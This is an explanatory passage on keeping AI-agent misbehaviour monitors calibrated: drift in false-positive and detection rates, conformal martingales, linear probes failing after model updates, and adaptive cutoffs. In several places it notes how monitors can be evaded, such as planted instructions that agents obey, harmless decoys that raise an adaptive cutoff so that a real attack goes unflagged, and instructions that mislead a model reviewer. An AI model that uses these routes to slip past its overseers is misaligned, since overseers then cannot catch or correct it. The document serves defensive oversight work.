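A company that sets its cutoff in March may be running different tasks, or a different model, by June. The old cutoff may then produce more false alarms than reviewers can handle, or miss misbehaviour it used to catch.

### Three kinds of drift

Normal traffic shifts when agents get new or longer tasks, new tools or new languages. This can change the false-positive rate, as it did when Bista and colleagues moved a cutoff between email collections. Min and colleagues' general prompts were also poor calibration data for an email assistant, and Gao's calibration and test scenarios on AgentDojo evidently differed. After a traffic shift, the detector still catches the old kinds of misbehaviour in the old tasks as often as before.

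A model update can change both the false-positive rate and the detection rate, because the new model computes different hidden states from the same text. When only the misbehaviour changes, the detection rate changes but the false-positive rate stays the same.

| Change | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic shifts | Can rise or fall | Same for old misbehaviour in old tasks |
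| The monitored model is updated | Can rise or fall | Can rise or fall |
| Misbehaviour takes a new form | Same | Can rise or fall |
| Old misbehaviour becomes more common | Same | Same, but with more real flags |

Real changes often combine several of these. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that drift can also start in the retrieval system, the tools, user feedback or the refusal policy. For example, a new search tool changes normal work and gives attackers a new place to plant instructions.

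### How much a small shift can cost

When normal traffic shifts, the average false-positive rate is still at most $\alpha + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the total variation distance between the old distribution of normal scores, $P$, and the new one, $Q$:

$$\varepsilon = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

A score above the cutoff is one of the events $A$, so $Q(S>t) \le P(S>t) + \varepsilon$ for any fixed $t$. The average of $P(S>t)$ over calibration sets is at most $\alpha$.

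With a limit of 0.1%, a distance of 1% allows the false-flag rate to reach 1.1%, eleven times the limit. At that rate, the example company would get 1,100 false flags a day instead of 100. The same distance also allows the rate to fall to zero, which reviewers may welcome even though the detector has probably become less sensitive.

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves a more general bound of this kind, in which the distance is between scores rather than raw data. A company can therefore add ten languages without harm if normal tasks in those languages score like the old tasks.

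The bound is hard to use as a check because, according to *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), the total variation distance is impractical to estimate without knowing the two densities. An alternative is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest difference between the old and new scores in the share above any one cutoff. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) shows that it generally gives tighter bounds. But even if the company knew the old distribution exactly, it would need about 1.8 million new scores to measure this distance to within 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence. Since the company uses only one cutoff, counting the scores above it is easier.

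### When 160 flags arrive instead of 100

Suppose the company sets its cutoff at the tenth-highest of 10,000 calibration scores. It expects about 100 false flags a day, plus a few real ones that we can ignore for now. One day, reviewers receive 160 flags.

If the true false-positive rate were exactly 0.1% and flags were independent, the daily count would follow a Poisson distribution with a standard deviation of 10. A count of 160 or more would occur about once in 50 million days.

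But the company doesn't know the true rate. With the cutoff at the $r$-th highest of $n$ calibration scores, the true rate follows a $\mathrm{Beta}(r, n-r+1)$ distribution. The number of false flags among $N$ normal tasks then follows a beta-binomial distribution, with mean $m = Nr/(n+1)$ and a variance of roughly

$$m + \frac{m^2}{r}$$

The first term comes from ordinary daily variation, and the second from uncertainty in the cutoff. Here they are 100 and 1,000, so the standard deviation is about 33, and the probability of 160 or more flags is about 5%. On the first day after launch, 160 flags could easily be the result of an unlucky calibration set. With 100,000 calibration tasks and the cutoff at the 100th-highest score, that probability would be about 1 in 10,000.

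But an unlucky cutoff produces too many flags every day. If the count has averaged 100 a day for a month, the true rate must be close to 0.1%, and a sudden jump to 160 needs another explanation.

A burst of related flags can raise the daily count without any drift. If flags arrive in independent groups of ten, 160 or more will arrive on about 5% of days even then. The team should therefore merge near-identical flags before testing the count, or compare the count with the variation in past counts.

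Unusually low alarm counts matter too, because a cutoff that has become too strict will miss misbehaviour. But tied scores can keep the count low without any drift.

Companies with less traffic need longer to detect a change in the false-flag rate. One with 1,000 tasks a day expects about one false flag a day at the same 0.1% rate. If it investigates whenever a ten-day period brings 16 or more flags, it will have a false alarm in about 5% of periods when the rate hasn't changed, and it will catch a doubled rate in about 84% of the periods when there is one.

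### Telling drift from an attack

The company can't tell from the count alone why it has 160 flags. A new customer's harmless tasks might account for the extra 60, or an attacker might have planted instructions that 60 agents obeyed. If the team assumes drift and raises the cutoff until the count returns to 100, reviewers may miss an attack.

Reviewers can usually tell traffic drift from an attack by reading a random sample of the flags. Suppose eight of the 160 flags would be real under drift and 60 would be real under an attack. In a sample of 20 flags, reviewers would find at least four real cases less than 2% of the time under drift, but more than 95% of the time under an attack. Reading 20 flags takes five hours at 15 minutes each. The sample has to be random because the highest-scoring flags may all come from one customer or one job.

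This assumes that reviewers recognise every real case they open. If they recognise only half, they need to read about 40 flags to tell an attack from drift as clearly. If the misbehaviour is so subtle that they recognise none of it, the attack will look like drift.

When reviewers are short of time, a language model can read every flag while people read a sample to correct its count. Suppose the model calls 70 of 160 flags real. In the 20 that people also read, it calls nine real and they call seven, so it overcounts by ten percentage points. Subtracting that from its overall figure of 44% leaves 34%, or about 54 real cases. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses a similar mix of human and model labels to monitor a question-answering model. It reports shorter delays before alarms, with a false-alarm rate below its 15%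 target throughout. People should still read a sample every time, because planted instructions could mislead the language model.

### Comparing whole score distributions

A team can also compare all of today's scores with the calibration scores, usually with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This uses far more data than the flag count, but most of those scores come from ordinary tasks and are far from the cutoff.

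The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can miss a serious rise in false positives. With 10,000 calibration scores and 100,000 live scores from one day, the largest gap between their cumulative distributions has to reach about 1.4 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. A rise in the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1.1% can produce a gap of only 1 point, so the test would probably miss it. Counting flags would reveal the change, because there would be about 1,000 more each day.

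The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can also raise alarms about harmless changes in the middle of the score distribution. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* compared it with a check that estimates the false-positive rate at the cutoff. This check runs stored normal prompts through the updated model and bases its estimate on the mean and standard deviation of their scores. It caught 91.8% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 89.8% of the others. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test caught more of the cases with such a change but cleared only 54.3% of the others.

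General-purpose drift detectors also vary widely in how many shifts they detect. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected 30% of the smallest shifts, after an average of 7.4 days, and 90% of the largest, after 2.0 days. Maximum mean discrepancy, another common measure of the difference between two samples, detected no shifts of any size.

Comparing whole distributions is more useful for finding the cause of a change. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a system for monitoring a language model's decisions, measures how far the hidden states of each input lie from a reference pool, separately from its checks on the decisions. If a company's flag count and this distance both jump, new kinds of input are a likely cause. *SHIFT-JEV* also sets each alarm level by simulation, so that at most 5% of streams without a shift raise an alarm.

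### Evidence that accumulates over time

A team that tests its flag count every day at the 5% level will get about 18 false drift alarms a year. Conformal test martingales avoid this by combining the evidence from all days into one number. According to *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019), every method then known for testing exchangeability online was based on them.

Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, explain the method as a gamble. A tester starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each new conformal p-value before seeing it. If the scores are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no betting strategy makes a profit on average. A large profit is therefore evidence of drift. Each bet is a function $h$ whose average over that range is 1, and the capital after $n$ tasks is

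$$M_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} h_i(p_i)$$

Ville's inequality limits the chance that the capital ever reaches a level $c$ while the scores remain exchangeable:

$$\Pr(M_n \ge c \text{ for some } n) \le \frac{1}{c}$$

With an alarm at $c = 100$, the chance of ever having a false alarm is at most 1%, however often the team checks.

Each p-value has to be based on the rank of a task's score among all the scores so far, including live ones, with ties broken at random. If the p-values all used one fixed calibration set, they would not be independent, and a cutoff that was off by chance would look like drift.

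Vovk and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts wine quality. They trained the model on white wines and then gave it red ones. With the alarm threshold set at 100, the median delay ranged from 29 to 720 red wines, depending on which score they used.

Their bets have the form $h(p) = 1 + \epsilon(p - 0.5)$, where $\epsilon$ is −1, 0 or 1. These work well when many scores move, but not when the change is confined to the top 0.1%. If 1% of tasks begin to outscore everything else, the bet on small p-values still loses about 4% of its capital per task. It is better to bet directly on the share of tasks in the top $\alpha$:

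$$h(p) = \begin{cases} 2 & \text{if } p \le \alpha \\[2pt] \dfrac{1-2\alpha}{1-\alpha} & \text{if } p > \alpha \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha$ = 0.1%, the capital doubles whenever a task ranks in the top 0.1% and falls by about 0.1% otherwise. If the company has a month of stable records and then a day with 160 tasks in the top 0.1%, that day multiplies the capital by about 55,000.

The trouble is that an ordinary day, with 100 such tasks, divides the capital by about 20 trillion. After a month of ordinary days, a real change would take far too long to win that back. Vovk and colleagues therefore recommend procedures such as CUSUM, which compares the current capital with its lowest earlier value:

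$$\gamma_n = \max_{i<n} \frac{M_n}{M_i}$$

If the alarm goes off when $\gamma_n \ge c$, the average wait for the first false alarm is at least $c$ tasks, though this no longer limits the chance of ever having one. For that average to be at least a month, the company needs to set $c$ to about 3 million. With that value of $c$, if the count stays at 160 a day, the alarm comes on the second day.

An alarm shows only that the scores are not exchangeable. The cause may be harmless, such as a difference between weekday and weekend traffic. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses two martingales to try to reduce such alarms. The first tracks only the inputs. When it detects a shift, the method reweights the second martingale's calibration data to match the new inputs, and the second martingale raises an alarm if the reweighting doesn't account for the results. If only the second martingale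 reacts, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed.

In a test on medical spending data, a harmless shift triggered an alarm from an ordinary martingale but not from the weighted one. For harmful shifts in the same data, both martingales raised an alarm after about 115 observations, while a method that tracked errors directly needed 475 to 537.

*WATCH* requires the true outcome for each observation, but a misbehaviour monitor has true outcomes only for the few tasks that people review. The guarantee in *WATCH* also assumes that each new observation may depend on earlier values but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues added this condition after finding that their original theorem was wrong without it, though they say the change doesn't affect their experiments. An attacker who changes tactics after each failed attempt could violate this condition.

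### Probes after a model update

Unlike a gradual change in traffic, a model update has a known date, at least for a company that controls its own model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, June 2026) benchmarks what happens to a linear probe when the model changes and the probe doesn't. Duan trained probes for four tasks on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied up to 12 updates to each model. Testing five versions of each probe at six layers gave 2,520 cases.

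The updates were quantization, which stores the model's numbers with less precision to save memory, and forms of fine-tuning that add small trainable matrices to the model. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop. Large drops occurred in only 1.9% of the quantization cases, but in 43% to 54% of the fine-tuning cases. The worst results came from fine-tuning a quantized model.

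The table gives medians for each task across all the updates:

| What the probe detects | Change in AUROC | Change in detection at 1% false positives | Change in detection at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | −0.024 | −10.0 points | −8.7 points |
| High-stakes requests | −0.014 | −11.7 points | −6.9 points |
| Personal information | −0.089 | −6.7 points | −13.8 points |
| Refusal or compliance | −0.005 | −3.3 points | −1.7 points |

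The high-stakes probe's AUROC fell by only 0.014, but its detection rate at the stricter false-positive rate fell by almost 12 percentage points. The detection figures are rough because each test set had at most about 150 normal examples, so a 1% false-positive rate allows the probe to flag only one or two of them.

Retraining a probe on the updated model recovered nearly all the lost performance, so the information was still in the hidden states but in a different direction. Duan repaired the old probes without labels. He ran the same prompts through both models, fitted a map from the new hidden states back to the old ones, and applied the old probe to the mapped states. Of 216 cases, 105 needed no repair, and the map repaired the other 111.

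A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half the lost AUROC or brought AUROC back above 0.70. This criterion is lenient, although harmfulness and personal-information probes returned to about their original AUROC. Meeting it also does not show whether the old cutoff still works, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

Suppose scores for normal behaviour follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A cutoff of 3.09 flags 0.1% of them. If an update adds 1 to every score, for normal behaviour and misbehaviour alike, the AUROC stays the same, but the false-positive rate rises to 1.8%, or about 1,800 false flags a day. If the update subtracts 1 instead, the company gets about two false flags a day and misses much more misbehaviour.

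Real updates have had effects of this size. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* froze probes at a 1% false-positive rate and measured 18 cases across 16 public model updates. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 cases, and none would have counted as a failure under Duan's criteria.

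The same study tried realigning the probe. Ridge regression, a common kind of map, preserved the AUROC in all 27 tests, but the false-positive rate at the old cutoff was never within a factor of 1.5 of its target. A map restricted mainly to rotating the hidden states did better, but the rate was still outside that range in 13 of the 27 tests. A team that realigns its probe after an update therefore still has to run normal tasks through the new model and count how many score above the cutoff.

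### When detection falls and the flag count doesn't

On an average day, the company's detector produces 76 false flags and eight real ones. If it stopped catching misbehaviour altogether, the daily count would fall from 84 to 76, a drop smaller than the ordinary day-to-day variation. None of the checks on normal scores would reveal the failure either.

Probes can fail in this way because they often learn features of their training data that have little to do with misbehaviour. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on hidden states to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Accuracy was above 98% on new examples from the same datasets. On other datasets, one classifier for Llama-3.1-70B passed 94.6% of harmless requests but caught only 0.5% of the harmful ones in HarmBench, a standard collection. A team watching that detector's flags would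 have seen a moderate rise in false alarms, but no sign that it was missing almost all of those harmful requests.

To find out what the classifiers had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request and keep the rest of the wording. "How to make a bomb", for example, became a question about making bread. The classifiers correctly passed only 8% to 37% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, the classifiers passed 83% to 100%. Harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a Python process, also raised false alarms between 40% and 80% of the time.

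Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found a smaller but still serious gap with much more varied training data. He combined 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts, then repeatedly trained a probe on all but one and tested it on the one left out. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC fell from 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation to 0.912. At a fixed cutoff of 0.5, results varied enormously between datasets:

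| Dataset left out | Type | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Attacks through an agent's tools | 98.9% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 42.8% |
| Dolly | Harmless instructions | 0.4% |
| Enron | Harmless emails | 17.4% |

On a smaller model, Qwen-3.5-2B, the share of InjecAgent attacks detected was 0%.

Fomin also broke the hidden states into more interpretable features and looked at the 50 with the most weight in the classifier. In two models, 28% and 44% of these lost at least about half their weight, or changed sign, when he left out a single dataset, which suggests they were shortcuts for recognising that dataset. These percentages depend heavily on how large a loss he chose to count. Removing the 14 shortcut features found in Llama changed the AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, so he doesn't claim they caused the gap. Seven standard methods for making classifiers generalise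 better also failed to close the gap. Kramár and colleagues describe robustness to such shifts as a difficult open problem, for language-model classifiers as well as probes.

The only direct way to monitor how much misbehaviour a detector catches is to run known misbehaviour through it. Suppose the company scores 50 staged cases each week, and the detector normally catches 80% of them. It will catch fewer than 34 in about 1.4% of weeks if its detection rate is still 80%, and in about 99% of weeks if the rate has fallen to 50%. The test takes no reviewer time, because software can check whether each score exceeds the cutoff.

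The staged cases have to differ from the training data in wording, format and source. Otherwise, a probe that relies on shortcuts will keep catching them after it has stopped catching real attacks. Even varied cases cover only the kinds of misbehaviour the team has thought of, so reviewers still need to read a random sample of unflagged tasks.

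## Recalibrating the cutoff on live traffic

The simplest way to fix a cutoff that no longer fits is to set it again. The team freezes the updated detector and repeats the original calibration on recent normal tasks. If the model or the probe has changed, the team also has to rescore any old tasks it keeps, because old and new scores aren't comparable.

Before an updated model goes live, a team can set a provisional cutoff by running stored transcripts through the model and reading its hidden states. But those transcripts contain the old model's words and actions, so the team should replace the cutoff once the new model has produced enough transcripts of its own.

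### How far back to look

With a limit of 0.1%, the example company needs 2,995 tasks for a 95% confidence guarantee. It completes about 4,000 tasks an hour, so it could collect them in under 45 minutes. But tasks from one hour of the night may be very different from a full week's tasks. A longer window gives a steadier cutoff and a more representative mix of tasks, but it includes older traffic.

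Suppose $k$ normal tasks a day score above the ideal cutoff, and drift raises that number by a fraction $g$ each day. A window of $W$ days contains about $kW$ such tasks, which gives a relative sampling error of $1/\sqrt{kW}$. The average task in the window is $W/2$ days old, so the cutoff lags behind the traffic by about $gW/2$. The sum of the squared errors is smallest at

$$W = \left(\frac{2}{k\,g^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

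With 100 such tasks a day and drift of 1% a day, the best window is about six days:

| Window | Sampling error | Error from drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10% | 0.5% |
| 7 days | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| 28 days | 1.9% | 14% |

A seven-day window is the natural choice because it covers both weekdays and weekends. If high scores come in related groups of ten, the best window is about 13 days. A company with 1,000 tasks a day needs a window of about 27 days, and its alarm rate will still typically be off by about 23%. After a sudden change, such as a model update, the formula doesn't apply, and the team should discard all data from before the change.

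### Confidence over a year of resets

If the company resets its cutoff every week at 95% confidence, two or three of the year's 52 cutoffs could easily allow too many false alarms. To be 95% confident that none of them does, it can use a union bound: the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. Each reset may then fail with probability 0.05/52, or about 0.1%. At a limit of 0.1%, the sample-size formula for a single reset gives

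$$n \ge \frac{\log(0.05/52)}{\log(1-0.001)} \approx 6{,}944$$

independent normal tasks for each reset, compared with 2,995 for one reset alone. The weekly sets don't have to be independent of each other, so the windows can overlap.

The company can collect 6,944 tasks in less than two hours, so the stricter cutoff is a bigger drawback than the wait. With 10,000 calibration tasks, the company would have to use the second-highest score as the cutoff instead of the fifth-highest. This would cut the expected number of false flags from 50 a day to 20, but the detector would miss more misbehaviour. With 100,000 tasks, the company would use the 70th-highest score instead of the 84th-highest.

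As with a single reset, the extra confidence matters more when alarms halt agents than when they go to a review queue. In either case, it doesn't account for drift during the week after each reset.

### Reweighting old calibration data

When the mix of tasks changes but each kind of task stays the same, the team can keep its old calibration set and give more weight to the kinds that have become more common. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) shows how to do this for prediction intervals, and Hennhöfer and colleagues describe the version for anomaly detection.

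Let $X_i$ be the features of task $i$, such as its language, and let $w(x)$ be how common those features are among new normal tasks divided by how common they were among old ones. The weighted p-value of a new task is

$$p^w = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(X_i)\,\mathbf{1}\{S_i \ge S_{n+1}\} + w(X_{n+1})}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(X_i) + w(X_{n+1})}$$

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value, and the proof for general weights is similar. If the $n+1$ tasks are exchangeable and we see them in shuffled order, each is equally likely to be the one from the new traffic. If the mix has changed, the probability for each task is proportional to its weight. So if the weights are correct, a new normal task has a weighted p-value of $\alpha$ or less with probability at most $\alpha$.

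Suppose 5% of 10,000 calibration tasks are in Swahili and the rest are in English. At the current cutoff, the detector flags 1% of the normal Swahili tasks and 0.05% of the English ones, or about 0.1% overall. If Swahili grows to 20% of traffic, the overall rate rises to 0.24%, or 240 false flags a day. The weighted method counts each Swahili calibration task four times and each English one 0.84 times, which brings the rate back within the limit.

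When the change is harder to describe, a team can train a classifier to tell old tasks from recent ones. If $\hat p(x)$ is the classifier's probability that a task is recent, the estimated weight is

$$\hat w(x) = \frac{\hat p(x)}{1-\hat p(x)}$$

This requires no labels for the recent tasks, and a constant error in the weights doesn't matter because it cancels in the p-value.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, using prediction intervals meant to miss 10% of outcomes. After they changed the mix of test cases, ordinary intervals missed 17.8%, while weighted intervals missed 9.2% with the true weights and 9.0% with estimated ones. This was a fairly easy test, with five features and a target error rate of 10%.

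Training the classifier on hidden states would be a mistake for a misbehaviour monitor, because a new attack would look like new traffic. The calibration tasks most like the attack would get large weights, which could raise the cutoff enough to hide it. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that when a change comes from one simple variable, the team can compute the weights from that variable alone. Language, customer and tool are therefore safer choices than hidden states.

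### When reweighting fails

Unequal weights make the calibration set less informative. A common estimate of its effective size is

$$\hat n = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(X_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(X_i)^2}$$

In the Swahili example, the 10,000 tasks have an effective sample size of about 6,800 after weighting. In the noise experiment, the missed share varied more from trial to trial with weighting, and the smaller effective sample size fully explained the extra variation.

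But the detector can miss every misbehaving task in one group even when the effective size is reasonable. Suppose a language grows from 0.1% of tasks to 5%. The calibration set contains ten tasks in that language, each with a weight of 50, and the set's effective size is still about 2,900. A new task in the language also has a weight of 50, so its p-value can't fall below 50/10,050, or about 0.5%. With a limit of 0.1%, the detector can never flag a task in that language, however extreme its score.

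If the calibration set contains no tasks of a new kind, the correct weight is infinite and the p-value is 1. Estimated weights can hide this. Tibshirani and colleagues' random forest sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, so they limited its output to between 0.01 and 0.99. This keeps the weights finite but doesn't supply the missing data. *KMM-CP* (2026), a newer weighting method, also requires the calibration set to cover the new traffic.

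The exact guarantee also no longer holds when the weights are estimated, as Hennhöfer and colleagues note. They add that weighting can break the positive dependence that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure relies on, so their software uses a different procedure to limit the share of flags that are false.

For a company with 100,000 tasks a day, collecting a fresh sample is usually simpler than reweighting the old one, since a language that makes up 5% of traffic produces 5,000 tasks a day. Reweighting is more useful when reviewers have carefully checked the old calibration set but not the new traffic, or when a small company would have to wait weeks for a fresh sample.

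### A cutoff that moves after every task

A team can also adjust its cutoff continuously. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed a method for forecasts, in which an error means that the outcome fell outside the predicted range. It replaces the fixed limit $\alpha$ with a level $\alpha_t$ that changes after each observation:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

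Here $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the step. An error lowers the level, which widens the next predicted range. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks with a target error rate of 10%. The method stayed close to the target throughout, while a fixed level missed it badly for some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

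For a monitor, a flag takes the place of an error. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, describe a more direct version called quantile tracking, which moves the cutoff $\tau$ itself:

$$\tau_{t+1} = \tau_t + \eta\,(\mathrm{flag}_t - \alpha)$$

At $\alpha$ = 0.1%, each flag raises the cutoff by almost $\eta$, and each unflagged task lowers it by a thousandth of $\eta$. The cutoff therefore stays level when one task in 1,000 is flagged.

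To see why this controls the flag rate, add up the updates over $T$ tasks:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{flag}_t - \alpha = \frac{\tau_{T+1}-\tau_1}{\eta\,T}$$

Suppose all scores lie between $a$ and $b$, and the cutoff starts in that range. Once the cutoff is above $b$, nothing can raise a flag, so it falls. Once it is below $a$, every task raises a flag, so it rises. It can leave the range by at most one step, which gives

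$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{flag}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{b-a+\eta}{\eta\,T}$$

The proof requires only that scores are bounded, so the result holds even if an attacker chooses every task. For scores between 0 and 1 and $\eta$ = 0.01, the total number of flags always stays within 101 of its expected value. The company would get at most 201 flags on the first day and at most 36,601 in the first year, compared with an expected 36,500.

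But a useless detector can satisfy the adaptive guarantee, just as it can satisfy the ordinary conformal one. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the adaptive guarantee as weaker, because it holds only on average over the whole stream.

### Step sizes at strict limits

Gibbs and Candès used a step size of $\gamma$ = 0.005 with a 10% target. That step is far too large for a 0.1% target. A single flag lowers the level from 0.001 to about −0.004, and the detector flags nothing while the level is negative. Each unflagged task raises the level by only 0.000005, so flagging can't resume for about 800 tasks, or 12 minutes. The long-run flag rate would be close to its target, but only because of these repeated gaps in detection.

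With a step a thousand times smaller, one flag lowers the level by 0.5% of its value. But a burst of just under 200 flags still brings it almost to zero, and a day without flags restores only half of the level.

Quantile tracking avoids the infinite cutoffs, but its step size must be chosen carefully. Angelopoulos and colleagues usually use a tenth of the highest recent score, which worked well in their forecasting tests. If a monitor's cutoff is already near the top of the range, a step that large could push it above every score the detector normally produces after a single flag. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) explains that, in general, aggressive settings recover quickly after a change but can oscillate, while slow ones can leave the error rate too high for a long time. It proposes running several settings at once and combining them.

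### Why a surge of misbehaviour raises the cutoff

In forecasting, every error is a mistake. In monitoring, a flag can be correct, and quantile tracking counts real flags and false ones alike. It therefore controls

$$(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR} + \pi\,\mathrm{TPR}$$

rather than the false-positive rate.

Suppose the number of misbehaving tasks rises from 10 to 200 a day. A fixed cutoff with an 80% detection rate would flag 160 of them, along with about 100 normal tasks. A tracker would raise the cutoff until total flags fell back to about 100 a day, so it would miss at least half of the misbehaving tasks. If flags also halt agents, at least 60 more misbehaving tasks a day would finish than with the fixed cutoff.

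Reviewers would probably notice a surge this large because most of their flags would be real, but they could no longer detect it from the daily flag count. An attacker could also raise the cutoff by submitting strange but harmless tasks. A hundred of them would raise it by as much as a full day without flags lowers it, and the attacker could carry out the real attack before it comes back down.

One remedy is to cap how far the cutoff can rise in a day. With a cap of $20\eta$, a burst of 100 extra flags would raise it only a fifth as much. But flags beyond the cap drop out of the sum in the proof, so the long-run limit no longer holds. Reviewers would also be overloaded for longer after a harmless change in traffic.

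Another option is to freeze the cutoff when daily flags are unusually high, for instance above 130, until reviewers have read a random sample and decided whether the cause is drift or an attack. This works for sudden surges, but an attack that grows slowly over two months might never trigger the freeze.

The best remedy is to leave real flags out of the update:

- When reviewers find that a flag is false, the cutoff rises by $\eta(1-\alpha)$.
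- When they find that a flag is real, it doesn't move.
- When a task isn't flagged, it falls by $\eta\alpha$.

The same calculation then limits false flags, and a surge of misbehaviour that reviewers recognise no longer raises the cutoff. Treating every unflagged task as normal introduces almost no error. Even if 1% of them were misbehaving, the permitted number of false flags would be only about 1% too high. Reviewers already read the flagged tasks, so the method takes no extra time while the queue is within budget.

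Recalibration depends on the reviewers' judgement, because a real case that they mistake for a false alarm raises the cutoff. Their verdicts also arrive hours late, so the cutoff can't adjust quickly. Harmless decoys would still raise it.

These conclusions come from the update rule, not from tests on real monitors. For a company this large, a weekly reset is simpler and harder for an attacker to steer. A continuous update is more attractive when a weekly reset would miss day-to-day changes in traffic.

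### Labels from flagged tasks only

Reviewers mostly read flagged tasks, so their verdicts are a biased sample of the traffic. Bista and colleagues note that confirmed-legitimate emails are also a biased sample. Some were cleared automatically, some by analysts and some by customers, and each route selects a different kind of email.

A team can set the new cutoff too low or too high. It would set it too high if it built the calibration set from all the tasks that reviewers confirmed as normal in a month, which include about 2,760 false flags and 600 random checks. At a limit of 0.1%, the cutoff would be the third-highest of these 3,360 scores. Because reviewers read every flag, that is also the third-highest score among all three million normal tasks that month. The new cutoff would produce about one false flag every ten days and catch very little misbehaviour.

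The opposite mistake is to leave out flagged tasks because they look suspicious. The new cutoff then flags the top 0.1% of the remaining tasks as well as everything above the old cutoff, so the false-positive rate doubles to about 0.2%. If the team does this every week, the rate reaches about 1.1% after ten resets.

The solution is to record each task's probability of an audit, $q_i$, and count every audited task $1/q_i$ times. The estimated number of normal tasks above a score $s$ is

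$$\hat N_0(s) = \sum_{i\ \text{audited and normal}} \frac{\mathbf{1}\{S_i > s\}}{q_i}$$

This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. A normal task above $s$ is audited with probability $q_i$ and adds $1/q_i$ to the total if it is audited, so it adds 1 on average and the estimate is unbiased. If reviewers read every flagged task, $q_i = 1$ for those tasks. With 20 random checks among 99,900 unflagged tasks, each checked task counts as about 5,000 tasks.

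The estimate works only if tasks are selected for audit at random and every task has some chance of selection. If reviewers choose tasks that look interesting, nobody knows $q_i$.

### What random audits cost

Twenty random checks a day rarely include a task just below the cutoff, but the team most needs information about those tasks when it considers lowering the cutoff. It can check more of them without adding reviewers, for example by drawing five of the 20 checks from the 100 highest-scoring unflagged tasks and the other 15 from the rest. Each task in the first group then has a 1 in 20 chance of being checked, and each of the others has a chance of about 1 in 6,650.

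In a month, reviewers would read 150 tasks from just below the cutoff. If three of these are real cases, each counts for 20, which suggests about two a day among the 100 daily tasks in that range. The 95% interval is wide, from about 0.4 to 6 a day, but the estimate gives the team some idea of what a looser cutoff would catch. A single case found among the other tasks would imply about 220 missed cases a day, but an estimate based on one case is far too uncertain to act on.

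The 20 checks take a sixth of the reviewers' time. If the team spent that time on the next 20 tasks below the cutoff instead, and 2% of those involved real misbehaviour, it would find one more case about every two and a half days. The checks still seem worthwhile, because they provide the only direct evidence of what the detector misses in live traffic.

Audit probabilities can also correct the continuous update. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024), which deals with robots that learn from an expert who is only sometimes available, divides each step by the probability of seeing the answer:

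$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \frac{\gamma}{q_t}(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t)\,\mathrm{obs}_t$$

Here $\mathrm{obs}_t$ is 1 if the answer is available and 0 otherwise. If 160 flags arrive and reviewers read a random 100, each false flag they find should count 1.6 times. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) explains that rarer labels require larger steps. A random check with a probability of 1 in 5,000 would make the step 5,000 times as large, so it is better to assume that unflagged tasks are normal.

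### Research on partial feedback

Several recent papers study online conformal methods for settings where only some of the correct answers are revealed. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback*, keep the long-run guarantee when feedback is intermittent. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024), in *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, consider a system that learns the correct answer only if that answer was among those the system offered, much as a monitoring team learns the truth mainly about the tasks it flags. Their method assumes independent data from one distribution. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) drops that assumption.

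*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies the setting closest to a misbehaviour monitor. Its system either makes a prediction or requests the true label, never both, so it never gets the true label for a case it predicts. It requests labels at random and uses them to estimate how well each possible threshold would have done.

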